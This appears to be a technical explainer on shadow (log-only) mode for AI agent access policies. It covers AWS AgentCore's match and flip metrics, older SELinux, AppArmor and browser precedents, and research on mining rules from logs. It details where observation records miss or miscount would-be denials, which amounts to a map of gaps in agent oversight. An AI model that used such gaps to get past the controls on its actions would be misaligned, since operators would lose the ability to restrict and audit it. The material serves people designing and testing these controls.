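# Shadow mode for AI agent policies: what an observation period can and cannot show before rules are enforced

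## What is shadow mode, and what is it used for?

Shadow mode is a way to test access rules on a working system. Software checks each action against the rules and records whether they would allow it, but lets the action go ahead either way. Administrators have long tested rules this way on operating systems and websites. Companies now do the same with AI agents, because an agent may be able to send money or delete files, and a badly written rule can stop it from doing its job.

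After a week or two in shadow mode, the company has a record of what the agent did and what the rules would have stopped. On the strength of that record, someone decides whether to switch the rules on. The record covers a limited stretch of past behaviour with nothing blocked, while the decision concerns future behaviour with the rules in force, so the step from one to the other needs an argument. (Engineers also use "shadow mode" for running a candidate model beside a live one and comparing the outputs, which is a different practice.)

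### Agents, tool calls and policies

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing and making a series of tool calls. A tool is an outside function, such as a database query or a payment service, and a tool call is one request to that function with its arguments, such as "Issue a refund of $80 on invoice 1142." A trace is the ordered record of the calls in one run.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) identifies two features of these sequences that matter for writing rules. A language model picks each step during the run, so the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task. Whether a step is harmful can also depend on the steps before it. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an email sent after the agent has read confidential records may be a leak.

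A hypothetical finance agent reads invoices, issues refunds, exports the accounts at the end of each month, and can delete records. Its operators observe it for 14 days, the observation window, before they enforce any rules. In that time it makes 10,000 tool calls in 500 sessions of 20 calls each, or about 36 sessions a day.

A policy is a set of rules that determines whether each tool call is allowed. (In reinforcement learning, the same word means a trained decision function.) A rule may depend on the tool alone (the agent may read invoices), on the arguments (refunds may not exceed $200), or on earlier calls (no refund unless the agent has read the invoice in the same session). Kaptein and colleagues cover all of these with one function. It takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed action and whatever the organisation knows about its other agents, and returns the probability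 that the action breaks the rule. Ordinary access control is the simplest case, where the function ignores the history and the arguments, and returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 if it is not.

That simplest case follows the principle of default-deny, under which the system blocks any call that the policy does not expressly permit. SUSE, a Linux distributor, describes the enforcing mode of the security system SELinux the same way. Whoever writes the policy does not have to foresee every harmful call, but any necessary call left off the list will be blocked. If nobody lists the month-end export, for example, the finance agent works well for weeks and then fails on the last day of the month.

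### Shadow mode and enforcement

In shadow mode, software between an AI agent and its tools intercepts each call, checks it against a candidate policy, and passes it on whatever the result. Under enforcement, the software makes the same check but stops denied calls from reaching the tool. A would-be denial is a call that went through but that the candidate policy would have blocked. Products use various names for shadow mode, including log-only (Amazon's term), observe, audit and dry-run.

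*Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how safely agents use tools, compares observe mode and enforce mode with a third mode in which no policy is loaded. In observe mode, the agent receives the same standing instructions, tool descriptions and tool responses as it would with no policy, so it gets no sign that its calls are being checked. In enforce mode, it finds out only when a call returns a denial message. An observation period therefore measures what the agent attempts without affecting its behavior, but because no calls are denied, the record contains no examples of what the agent does after a refusal.

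PayPal uses shadow mode in production for a related purpose. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which more than 12,000 PayPal developers reach language models. Its rules govern which models people may use and how much they may spend, not which tools an agent may call, but shadow mode works the same way. For a pilot programme, administrators can set enforcement to off, shadow (evaluate and log only) or authoritative. They start in shadow because a spending cap counts money already spent in the current period, so a monthly cap that takes effect on the 20th can immediately block people for what they spent on the 5th.

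Shadow mode also reveals faults in the checking software itself. When PayPal's gateway hits an error while evaluating a spending rule, it denies the request if the rule is in force, but only logs the error if the rule is in shadow mode. The company can then fix a broken rule before it blocks anyone.

### Wrongful denial, wrongful permission and excess permission

A policy can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful denial blocks a call that the agent legitimately needed, as when a $200 limit stops a proper refund of $240. A wrongful permission allows a call that should have been blocked, as when the same limit lets the agent refund $150 to a fraudster. Kaptein and colleagues describe both failures, the first in policies that are too restrictive and the second in policies that are too permissive.

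A useful policy must rarely allow actions it should block and rarely block actions it should allow. Blocking everything eliminates the first error but makes the agent useless, while allowing everything eliminates the second but provides no protection. Counting either error requires a judgement about what the agent should have done. For example, the log shows that a refund went out, but someone who knows the customer and the company's terms has to judge whether it should have.

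A separate measure is excess permission, which is a permission that the policy granted but the agent did not use in the later period. Anyone can count these by comparing the list of permissions with the later log, without judging whether any action was right or wrong. Suppose the finance agent may delete records but deletes none in the following month. That permission is excess for the month. It may be a danger if an attacker gains control of the agent, or it may be a sensible provision for a task that comes up twice a year. The agent's refund permission is not excess, because the agent uses it every day, yet the agent also used it to send the fraudster $150. A low count of unused permissions is therefore no evidence that the policy makes few wrongful permissions.

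### Origins in operating systems and browsers

SELinux restricts what each program on a Linux machine may do, such as which files it may read. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* explains that in permissive mode, SELinux denies nothing but logs every action it would have denied under enforcement. Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* shows an example of such a would-be denial, in which the log records a denial alongside the field "success=yes" because the program still got access.

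At first, administrators could only make a whole machine permissive, so studying one program meant lifting protection from all of them. Permissive domains later let them make a single program permissive and keep the rest under enforcement. Shadow mode always involves some loss of protection, because a rule prevents no harm while it is in shadow.

AppArmor, another Linux security system, has a complain mode, also called learning mode, which administrators use mainly to build up a program's profile, its list of permitted actions. In the procedure Novell documents, the administrator creates a rough profile, puts it into complain mode, and runs the program through its functions, for days or weeks if need be. A tool called aa-logprof then reads the log and proposes additions to the profile. The administrator reviews them, edits the resulting profile, and returns the program to enforce mode.

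Browsers have had a version of shadow mode since the early 2010s. A website can send the browser a content security policy, which lists the places from which a page may load scripts, images and other material. W3C's *Content Security Policy 1.0* (2012), a specification from the web's main standards body, adds a second, report-only header. The browser reports each violation of the report-only policy to the site's operator but doesn't block anything for violating it. The operator starts with a best estimate of how the site behaves, corrects the policy as reports arrive, and enforces it once confident. A site can send both headers at once, so an existing policy stays in force while the operator tries out a stricter one. Someone has to collect the reports, and MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, a current reference for web developers, warns that the header has no effect without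 a reporting instruction.

### Testing a rule and generating one

Operators of AI agents use shadow mode as operators of these older systems did, both to test rules that someone has already written and to generate rules from recorded activity. The second use has its own research field, called policy mining, which develops ways to derive access rules automatically from logs of past access.

To test a rule, a person first decides what the agent should be free to do, then uses the shadow mode record to correct that decision. The finance team chooses a refund limit of $200, runs it in shadow mode for the 14 days, and reads the would-be denials. Some are ordinary refunds on large orders, so the limit is too low or needs an exception. Others look odd, and the team is glad that the rule would have caught them.

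Testing matters more when there are many rules, because rules can combine in unintended ways. In Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, the software treats each rule's score as an independent chance of a violation and calculates the chance that at least one rule is broken. If three rules each give a call a score of 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.49. A system that blocks at 0.4 would block this call, although no single rule would have done so. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new policies in a "flag-only" mode and checking them against a representative sample of traces. Their advice is based on reasoning rather than an experiment, and two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which builds this kind of software.

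Generating rules from the record requires cleaner data than testing rules against it, because the record then determines what is allowed. If someone tricks the finance agent into refunding $900 to the wrong account during the 14 days, a test of the $200 limit flags the refund as a would-be denial for a reviewer to see, but a program that turns observed calls into permissions would allow it. Someone therefore has to remove any such calls before generating rules. This step is easy to miss in AppArmor's *aa-logprof* tool. According to its manual page, the default answer is "Allow" for events logged in complain mode and "Deny" for events logged under enforcement. An administrator who accepts every default approves everything the program did while the rules were not enforced.

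Red Hat is more cautious about its own equivalent, audit2allow, which turns logged SELinux denials into rules that permit the same access. *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux* advises administrators against using it as a first step. Denials often come from a mislabelled file or a changed setting, and a new permission would only hide the mistake. The guide also warns that an attacker may have compromised a program that requests major privileges.

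The record also has to be complete, because a generated policy is based only on the log. If the 14 days fall between two month-ends, the log contains no month-end export, so the policy has no rule for exports and the system blocks the first one under default-deny. The finance team knows about the export and can permit it in a written rule. Novell tells administrators to make the program access every file it will need, which is feasible when a person is deliberately working through the functions of a mail server. An agent observed in live use does whatever work happens to come in. Even a deliberate run through all its tasks would be a less reliable guide to the access it needs than it is for a mail server, since the agent may do the same task differently next time.

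Someone also has to decide how broadly each rule applies, because a log records individual past events and a useful rule has to cover future ones. In aa-logprof, an administrator can press one key three times and turn permission for a single image file into permission for a whole tree of directories. The agent's operators face the same choice with less to guide them. If the finance agent issued refunds of $12, $80 and $145, the log is consistent with a rule that allows refunds up to $145, up to $200, or of any amount. Someone who has read the company's refund terms can choose between these rules, but software that has only the log must use a convention, such as setting the limit at the highest amount seen so far. That limit would wrongly deny a legitimate refund of $146.

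## What does a record of would-be denials measure?

AWS documents the shadow mode of its agent platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, in enough detail to work out what each number in the record means. A gateway intercepts every call an agent makes to its tools, and a policy engine attached to the gateway holds the rules and decides whether to allow the call. AWS calls each rule a "policy", so "promoting a policy" means switching on one rule.

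### How AgentCore reaches a decision

A rule either permits or forbids the calls that match it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the engine combines the rules by default-deny and "forbid-wins", so a call goes through only if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does.

Operators can set log-only mode for a whole engine or for one rule. If one rule is in log-only mode, the engine leaves it out of the decision and still enforces the active rules. If the whole engine is in log-only mode, even its active rules block nothing. New rules are active by default, so a trial rule added to an enforcing engine without the log-only setting will be in force within a few seconds.

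*Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a test by a practitioner at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy. The practitioner sent refunds of $500 and $2,000 through an engine in log-only mode, expecting the rules to deny the larger one. Both refunds came back as successful. An operator can see the verdicts on log-only rules only by reading AgentCore's metrics or by turning on tracing and looking at individual calls.

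AgentCore reports a match when a log-only rule applies to a call. It reports a decision flip when adding that rule to the active rules would have changed the decision. In symbols, let A be the set of active rules and D(A, c) the decision they give on call c. A log-only rule r flips the decision on c if D(A ∪ {r}, c) differs from D(A, c).

Suppose the finance agent's active rules permit refunds but forbid any above $1,000, and the team adds a log-only rule that forbids refunds above $200. A refund of $80 doesn't match the new rule. A refund of $240 matches it and flips the decision from allow to deny, so it is a would-be denial. A refund of $1,500 also matches, but the active rules already deny it, so there is no flip. The record for these three calls shows two matches and one flip.

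A log-only permit can also register a flip, but only from deny to allow. For example, if the active rules do not permit deletions and the agent tries to delete a record, the gateway blocks the call and a log-only permit for deletions registers a flip. AgentCore counts flips in both directions under one metric, so interpreting the count requires knowing which type of rule produced it and the number of matches. The interpretations in this table follow from AWS's rules for combining permits and forbids.

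| Log-only rule | Matches | Flips | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | None | None | No call met the condition, or someone wrote the condition wrongly |
| Forbid | Some | None | The active rules already denied every matching call |
| Forbid | Some | Some | The flips are would-be denials |
| Permit | Some | None | The active rules already allowed the matching calls, or an active forbid blocked them |
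| Permit | Some | Some | The active rules denied calls that the new permit would allow |

Some products record only that a rule matched. Redpanda, a data-streaming company, offers guardrails that check the content of requests and responses rather than authorising tool calls. According to Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, an operator can set a guardrail's action to "None" so that the software records each match in the trace without intervening. If two guardrails match the same request, switching on either would stop it, so adding up their matches overstates how many requests the two would stop.

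AgentCore also reports when it does not finish evaluating the log-only rules on a call. The record for that call may lack matches or flips, but the enforced decision is unaffected. If this happened on 200 of the finance agent's 10,000 calls, a count of zero flips would be reliable for only 9,800 of them. AWS advises operators to set an alarm for a sustained rate of incomplete evaluations. AgentCore also caps the lists of matching and flipping rules at 1,000 entries per call, so operators with very many log-only rules need the metrics for full totals.

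### Promoting several rules together

AgentCore tests each log-only rule against the active rules and ignores the other log-only rules, so a team that plans to switch on several rules at once can't simply add up their flips. AWS gives no worked example, but its rules imply the following one.

Suppose the finance agent does not yet have permission to issue refunds. The team puts two rules into log-only mode, one that permits all refunds and one that forbids refunds above $200. The agent then tries to issue refunds of $150 and $300.

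| Rules in force | $150 refund | $300 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Active rules alone | Deny | Deny |
| Active rules and the new permit | Allow | Allow |
| Active rules and the new forbid | Deny | Deny |
| Active rules and both new rules | Allow | Deny |

The permit registers two flips and the forbid registers none, even though the forbid would stop the $300 refund once the permit is in force. From the counts alone, the team might wrongly conclude that the permit will release both refunds and that the forbid is useless. If the team promotes the forbid first, nothing changes for the agent, and AgentCore then tests the permit against active rules that include the forbid. On the same two calls, the permit would now register one flip, which is the correct number. Promoting the permit first would leave larger refunds unrestricted until the forbid was also promoted.

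If every log-only rule has zero flips, though, the team can promote them all together without changing any recorded decision, provided AgentCore fully evaluated all the rules on each call. Zero flips means that no log-only forbid matched a call that the active rules allowed, and no log-only permit matched a call that they blocked only because no active permit matched it.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

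AWS's description of log-only mode did not change between August and September 2026, but the mode now applies to more kinds of rules. InfoQ (2026) covered the release of Dogwood, an open-source language whose rules can depend on what an agent did earlier in a session. AWS built Dogwood separately instead of extending Cedar, its earlier policy language, but existing Cedar rules work in Dogwood unchanged. By late November, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* described these "temporal" rules as part of the same system of permits and forbids.

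Temporal rules complicate the flip count because they depend on AgentCore's session history, which records what actually happened. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the history records a completed permitted call as a response and a denied call as an error. A log-only rule denies nothing, so AgentCore checks later rules against a history that lacks the denials the rule would have made if enforced.

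This can make the count too high. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives the example of a cool-down rule that forbids a transfer if another transfer completed within the last minute. Suppose an agent attempts transfers at 0, 50 and 100 seconds, whether or not the rule is enforced. In log-only mode, all three complete, and the record shows two flips because the second and third each come 50 seconds after a completed transfer. Under enforcement, the gateway would block only the transfer at 50 seconds. The one at 100 seconds would go through because the last completed transfer would be the one at 0 seconds.

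The count can also be too low. Another of AWS's examples forbids transfers for three minutes after a balance lookup is denied. Suppose a team tests this rule alongside a second log-only rule that forbids the lookup. When the agent looks up a balance and then makes a transfer, the lookup succeeds, so the history contains no denial and the transfer rule never matches. The record shows one flip for the lookup and none for the transfer. With both rules in force, the gateway would block both calls.

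Temporal rules may be an exception to what AWS calls the core guarantee of log-only mode, that a log-only rule never affects the decision on a request. AWS warns that if an engine contains a temporal rule, any request without a session identifier fails with an error. Adding or updating a temporal rule also ends the engine's open temporal sessions, and the next request in each of them fails. AWS mentions no exemption for log-only rules. If there is none, adding a temporal rule just to observe it could interrupt a working agent, so it would be prudent to try this on a test gateway first.

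### Replacing a broad permission with narrow ones

One of AWS's code samples creates a rule, labelled for development, that permits all actions on a gateway, and another that permits a single weather tool. Before production, a team with rules like these would want to remove the broad permit and rely on narrow ones. The team cannot learn whether removing the broad permit is safe by testing the narrow ones in log-only mode.

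Suppose the finance agent has an active rule that permits everything, and the team adds a log-only rule that permits reading invoices and issuing refunds. When the agent reads an invoice, the new rule matches, but the call was already allowed, so there is no flip. When the agent exports the accounts, the new rule does not match, so there is no flip either. No call can produce one, because a permit can only turn a denial into an approval, and the broad permit leaves nothing denied except calls that a forbid blocks, which no permit can override. The team could record zero flips for a year, and exports would still fail once it removed the broad permit.

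The team can get its answer by putting the whole engine into log-only mode, making the narrow permits active, and taking the broad permit out of the decision. The engine then records what the complete candidate policy would decide on each call. If the team keeps the broad permit in the engine as a log-only rule, each of its flips marks a call that only the broad permit would allow. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends testing in this mode before enforcement begins. The disadvantage for an agent already in service is that the gateway no longer enforces any rule on that engine, including forbids that were protecting the agent.

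Replaying stored traces avoids this loss of protection. The team takes the calls the agent has already made, with their arguments, and runs them through the complete candidate policy on a separate system. If the policy includes temporal rules, the replay also has to track its own denials. For example, if the policy would have blocked a lookup, the replay has to treat that lookup as blocked when it evaluates the transfer that followed.

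A third method uses the live gateway and leaves the active rules in force. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a rule can include an "unless" condition, so the team could write one log-only rule that forbids every action unless it is reading an invoice or issuing a refund. An export would match that rule and flip the decision, just as removing the broad permit would. The exceptions must all go in one rule, because if the team wrote a separate forbid for each permitted action, the rule exempting invoice reads would flag every refund, and vice versa.

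### What a sustained zero means

AWS calls the flip count the key signal for deciding whether to promote a policy, and writes that "a sustained zero means promoting the policy will not block current traffic." This claim applies to adding one rule to those active now, on traffic like that recorded so far. It follows from the definition of a flip when the rule is a forbid that looks only at the current call. If the rule is a permit, the claim is true whatever the count, because adding a permit never blocks anything.

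A record of would-be denials does not show how a rule would treat traffic that differs from what was recorded. For example, if exports happen only at month-end and the observation period misses it, a log-only rule forbidding exports would show zero would-be denials. AWS does not define how long a zero must last to be "sustained", and even a long run of zeros only puts an upper limit on how often the rule would block similar calls in future.

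A zero also doesn't show that the rule would catch what its author intended. If someone enters the refund limit as $20,000 when they meant $200, the rule will register no flips because it almost never applies. The number of matches would also be zero, which should prompt the team to send a test refund of $250 and see whether the rule applies. AWS offers automated checks for some faults, such as conditions that can never be met, but its sample command for creating a log-only rule sets validation to ignore all findings. A team that copies the command may miss a warning that would have explained the zero.

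### Judging the calls

A flip shows that a rule disagrees with the decision the agent actually received, but not which of the two was right. A would-be denial becomes evidence of a wrongful denial only when someone judges that the agent legitimately needed the call, and AgentCore has no way to record that judgement. The judgement is a label in the statistical sense, meaning the correct answer against which the team measures the rule.

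Suppose 1,200 of the finance agent's 10,000 calls are refunds, and 40 of these are above the proposed $200 limit. Reviewers examine all 40 and decide that 34 were proper and six should have been stopped. The rule's precision, the share of flagged calls that should have been blocked, is 6 out of 40, or 15%. At $200, the limit would block between five and six proper refunds for every bad one it caught.

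Any wrongful permissions, such as the $150 refund to a fraudster, are among the other 1,160 refunds, which the rule did not flag. To estimate how many there are, the team has to review some of these refunds. If reviewers examine 300 at random and find three that should have been blocked, that 1% rate suggests about 12 among all 1,160. The rule's recall, the share of bad refunds that it catches, would then be 6 out of 18, or a third. Three cases are too few for a firm estimate. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is 34 bad refunds among the unflagged ones, which would lower recall to 15%.

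A team that reviews only the would-be denials will tend to end up with a more permissive rule than one that also samples the calls the rule didn't flag. Every mistake the team can find among the would-be denials is a wrongful denial, which is fixed by loosening the rule. Evidence for tightening it comes from bad calls that the rule failed to flag.

### Choosing a score threshold

Rules based on a score also need labels. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that AgentCore rules could use the results of Bedrock Guardrails, software that checks text for problems such as violent content or attempts to manipulate the model. A rule might forbid a call if its violence score is above 0.7. Raising that threshold blocks fewer legitimate calls but lets more threats through.

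AWS advises teams to start with a threshold that seems reasonable, such as 0.7, and leave the rule in log-only mode for "days or weeks" of real traffic. The teams then look at how the scores are distributed and compare them with the correct classifications. A team with prompts labelled as benign or malicious can calculate precision and recall at each threshold and choose the one that suits it best. For teams without labelled prompts, AWS suggests sampling from the high (0.8 to 1.0), low (0 to 0.2) and ambiguous (0.4 to 0.7) scores and having someone classify each sample.

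Precision measured on a labelled set may differ greatly from precision in live use, because it depends on how common malicious prompts are. Suppose a threshold flags 450 of the 500 malicious prompts in a test set and 10 of the 500 benign ones. Its precision is 450 out of 460, or 98%. In 10,000 live calls of which ten are malicious, the same threshold would flag nine malicious calls and about 200 benign ones, so its precision would be about 4%. The team needs to estimate how common attacks are in its own traffic before it can predict how many legitimate calls the rule will block.

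A team that samples by score must account for how many calls fall in each range. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 calls score above 0.8 and 9,000 score below 0.2, and reviewers classify 50 from each group. They find 45 malicious calls among the high scores and one among the low scores. Scaled up, that is about 90 malicious calls in the high range and 180 in the low range. An estimate based on a single call is very rough, but a low rate in a large group can produce more malicious calls than a high rate in a small one. AWS's suggested ranges also leave out scores between 0.7 and 0.8, just above the trial threshold, where a small adjustment to the threshold would change whether the rule blocks a call.

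AWS's procedure ends with updating the rule to the chosen threshold and promoting it. The sample command lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 and switches the rule on at the same time. The flips recorded during the trial were based on the 0.7 threshold, so they leave out any call that scored between 0.65 and 0.7. A team that had recorded no flips for a sustained period could therefore find the rule blocking calls as soon as it took effect. It would be safer to change the threshold while the rule is still in log-only mode and observe it for longer.

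The team might instead count the calls between 0.65 and 0.7 from the scores it already has, if AgentCore recorded them. AWS's documentation is unclear about whether it does. According to the description of the procedure, the rule emits a score for every request, but the list of metrics describes the score as one returned "for a matched LOG_ONLY policy". If a rule matches only when the score exceeds its threshold, a trial at 0.7 records no lower scores. The team could avoid this by setting the trial threshold close to zero, since a log-only rule blocks nothing at any threshold. Nearly every call would then count as a match, so the team would have to calculate the would-be denials at each possible threshold from the scores.

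## How are rules derived from access logs, and do they hold later?

Researchers developed policy mining for employees and ordinary programs, so most of the evidence comes from company systems rather than AI agents. Some of those systems have many months of logs, which lets researchers derive rules from one period and test them on the next.

### Why rules must allow more than the log contains

Xu and Stoller point out in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2018, first published in 2014) that a log gives "only a lower bound" on what people are entitled to do, which is the central difficulty in deriving rules from one. An accountant who may open any of 500 invoices might open 60 of them in a month, and a policy that permits only the logged actions would block the other 440. A useful policy has to permit some actions that nobody has taken yet.

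Xu and Stoller's algorithm generalises using attributes, which are facts about users and resources, such as a person's department or a file's type. In one example, the log for a computer science course's gradebook has three entries: the lecturer added a score, the lecturer read a score, and a student teaching assistant added a score. The algorithm starts with one entry and builds a narrow rule from details such as the person's position and department and the gradebook's course. It then replaces specific values with relationships where it can. Here, the relationship is that the lecturer teaches the course the gradebook belongs to.

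After merging and simplifying, the one remaining rule is that anyone who teaches a course may add and read scores in its gradebook. The assistant can now read scores, although the log has no example of an assistant doing so. The policy that the example started from has the same rule, so the generalisation was correct in this case.

To test the method more widely, Xu and Stoller wrote policies, generated artificial logs that contained only some of the permissions those policies granted, and compared the mined policies with the originals. Their similarity score divides the number of permissions that both policies grant by the number that at least one of them grants. When the log contained 60% of the permissions, a policy that granted only those permissions would score 0.6. The mined policies averaged 0.95, and fewer than 3% of the permissions they granted were absent from the original policies.

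These were favourable conditions, because the original policies used the same kind of rule that the algorithm looks for. The algorithm penalises each permission that goes beyond the log, and the best size for the penalty depends on how complete the log is, which an operator with a real log doesn't know. A rough guess was good enough in the cases that Xu and Stoller checked. With a log that was 80% complete, guesses between 70% and 90% changed the similarity by at most 0.04, but real logs can be far less complete.

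### Detecting over-broad rules in sparse logs

In his ETH Zurich doctoral thesis, *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, Cotrini Jimenez (2019) calls a log sparse if it contains less than 10% of all possible requests. The policies that Xu and Stoller's algorithm produced from sparse logs permitted almost none of the legitimate requests he held back for testing. Other algorithms produced rules that were too broad. He presents an algorithm, Rhapsody, meant to avoid both problems.

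Many earlier algorithms judged a rule by its confidence, or by measures that depend on it. Confidence is the share of the requests a rule would permit that already appear in the log as authorised:

Conf(r) = (authorised requests in the log that match r) ÷ (all possible requests that match r)

A rule can have high confidence overall and still permit a whole group of requests for which the log has no evidence. Rhapsody looks for such groups by adding further conditions to the rule and calculating the confidence of each narrower version. The rule's reliability is the lowest confidence it finds:

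Rel_T(r) = the minimum of Conf(r and r′), over all added conditions r′ that leave at least T possible requests

The thesis gives the example of an organisation with 48 employees and a single permission. The table compares two candidate rules, one permitting all French employees and the other permitting all engineers.

| Group | Employees | Authorised in the log | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All French employees** | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |
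| French engineers | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| French managers | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| French secretaries | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| French technicians | 4 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **All engineers** | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| French engineers | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| US engineers | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |

The rule for French employees has higher confidence than the rule for engineers. With T set to 4, however, the rule for French employees has a reliability of 0, because no French technician has ever used the permission, and the rule for engineers has a reliability of 0.5. Rhapsody keeps only rules whose reliability reaches a second threshold, 0.3 in this example, so it rejects the rule for French employees and keeps the one for engineers.

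This caution leads to some wrongful denials. In the example, the organisation's real policy also gives secretaries in the United States the permission, but none of them has requested it yet, so Rhapsody leaves them out. Cotrini Jimenez accepts this because people who are wrongly denied access usually report it, whereas a wrongful permission can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. He adds that requests missing from the log are probably infrequent, so correcting the denials should take little work. Both points assume that someone notices the denial and that the task can wait for a fix.

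The result also depends on T. If the organisation had only three French technicians, they would fall below the threshold of 4, and the reliability of the rule for French employees would be 0.8. Rhapsody would then accept the rule, which would give all three technicians access. Setting T to 1 would prevent this but could reject almost every general rule, because a single request that nobody has made yet has a confidence of zero. In the thesis's experiments, the best values of T were around 1% of all possible requests, and a few dangerous permissions could easily fall below that threshold.

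### Weighing coverage against excess permission

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, let the administrator choose how to trade one kind of error against the other. Their algorithm first finds combinations of attributes that recur in the log, such as a particular user working with a particular service from a particular region. Each combination becomes a candidate rule, with the score:

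score = coverage + ω × (1 − excess)

Coverage is the share of the remaining log entries that the rule would permit. Excess is the share of all possible actions that the rule would permit beyond those entries. The weight ω sets how much excess matters. The algorithm adds the highest-scoring rule to the policy, sets aside the log entries that the rule covers, and repeats until no entries are left. The finished policy therefore permits everything in the log, including any misuse.

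For example, a broad rule might cover 90% of the remaining entries with an excess of 20%, while a narrow rule might cover 60% with an excess of 1%.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Excess | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Score when ω = 1 | 1.70 | 1.59 |
| Score when ω = 10 | 8.90 | 10.50 |

Under the published formula, the algorithm picks the broad rule when ω is 1 and the narrow one when ω is 10. In the paper's account of its experiments, however, low values of ω produce narrower rules. Anyone reusing the method should check whether high or low values of ω produce narrower rules in their software.

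### Tightening a policy that someone has already written

Amazon's IAM-PolicyRefiner does not write a policy from scratch. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, describe how it takes a broad policy that a person has written and narrows the values in it, keeping the same structure so that the author can still recognise it. If P is the original policy, R the set of logged requests and P′ the refined policy, then:

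R ⊆ Granted(P′) ⊆ Granted(P)

The refined policy must permit every logged request and nothing that the original policy denied. Among the readable policies that meet both conditions, the tool selects the one that permits the least.

The paper's example is an instructor named Emma, whose teaching assistants download students' work, grade it and upload the results. Emma doesn't yet know the folder names or network addresses the assistants will use, so she writes a loose policy and holds practice sessions. The tool matches each logged request to the statement in her policy that permitted it. For each statement, it then computes the narrowest values that cover all the matching requests.

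| Permission | Emma's policy | Requests in the log | Refined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | Any folder | Folders under "fall" | Folders under "fall" |
| Download | Any "Get" action on any class file | Downloads of submitted and graded work under "fall" | The download action, anywhere under "fall" |
| Upload | Any "Put" action on any class file | Uploads of graded work under "fall/grade" | The upload action, anywhere under "fall/grade" |
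| Use encryption keys | Any action on any key, from any address | Encrypting and decrypting with one key, from addresses beginning 10.226 | Encrypting and decrypting with that key, from addresses beginning 10.226 |

The refined policy stops assistants from overwriting students' submissions, which Emma had worried about. It also lets assistants download submissions with file names that never appeared in the practice sessions. A list of the exact files in the log would have blocked those downloads.

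The tightest readable policy can still be too broad or too narrow. Emma also wanted to keep assistants away from work assigned to other groups, but the download rule lets them read everything under "fall", which would include the exam answers if she stored them there. Rhapsody's reliability test checks for this kind of unsupported subgroup, whereas IAM-PolicyRefiner finds the narrowest value that fits all the requests. The same policy will block the assistants' normal work if Emma names next term's folder "spring".

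How well the tool generalises also depends on the patterns it can use. D'Antoni and colleagues built a second version that starts from permissions an account has not used and adds a rule denying them. At first it could describe a set of actions only by a shared beginning or ending. When the unused actions came from different Amazon services, their names shared neither, so the narrowest pattern covering them was "all actions". For every role tested, the tool produced a rule that would have blocked everything. After the researchers let it use lists of separate patterns, it reduced the number of permitted actions by 57% on average.

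The people who approve the rules need to understand them. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) describes LANTERN, a system that uses a language model to write the code that reads an organisation's log files. A conventional algorithm based on Xu and Stoller's then derives the rules, and a language model explains them in plain language for managers. Kumar and colleagues kept the model from generating rules itself to reduce the risk of errors. The explanation can still omit a condition, though, so a manager who reads only the explanation may approve something different from the rule that takes effect. Kumar and colleagues evaluated LANTERN on synthetic data, so its performance on a real organisation's logs is still unknown.

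### Why the test period should come later

A common way to test a mined policy is to hold back a random part of the log, derive the rules from the rest, and see whether they permit the held-back requests. Cotrini Jimenez tested Rhapsody this way, mining rules from a random 80% of the log and testing them on the other 20%.

Testing rules on a held-back part of the log can miss rules that are too broad. In the example with 48 employees, no French technician appears in the log, so none can appear in the held-back part, and a rule that wrongly admits them passes the test. Cotrini Jimenez corrects for this by lowering a policy's score according to how many requests it permits that are not in the log. The correction penalises every generalisation that the log does not support, even one that matches the organisation's real policy. With this correction, Rhapsody's policies permitted more than 80%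 of the held-back authorised requests in most of his tests, and almost none of the denied ones.

The second weakness is that a random split mixes earlier and later events. Suppose the finance agent exports the accounts every month and its operators have a year of logs. If they hold back a random 20%, the remaining 80% will almost certainly contain at least one export, so the mined policy will permit exports and pass the test. If an operator has only 14 days of logs from between two month-ends, those logs contain no monthly export, so a policy mined from them has no basis for permitting one. Sanders and Yue give the example of an employee who moves to a new position. A random split puts some of the employee's new activity into the data used for mining, even though that activity could not have been logged before the move.

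They therefore derive rules from an "observation period", which corresponds to an observation window, and test them on the "operation period" immediately after it. This is closer to an operator's situation, but, as in shadow mode, the test cannot show how people would have responded to a denial.

### Results over 16 months at one company

Sanders and Yue used 4.7 million events from a software company's Amazon cloud account, covering 38 users over 16 months. The company's existing policy allowed everything, so it did not limit what people did.

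They measured two rates in each later period. The true positive rate is the share of attempted actions that the mined policy would have permitted. The false positive rate is the share of unused possible actions that it would have permitted, so a "false positive" here is an excess permission.

Changing the weight ω produces policies that range from narrow to broad, each with its own pair of rates. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises how well the method performs across all settings. A perfect method would have an area of 1, and random guessing would have an area of 0.5.

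| Observation period | AUC |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9963 |
| 15 days | 0.9985 |
| 30 days | 0.9993 |
| 45 days | 0.9991 |
| 60 days | 0.9987 |

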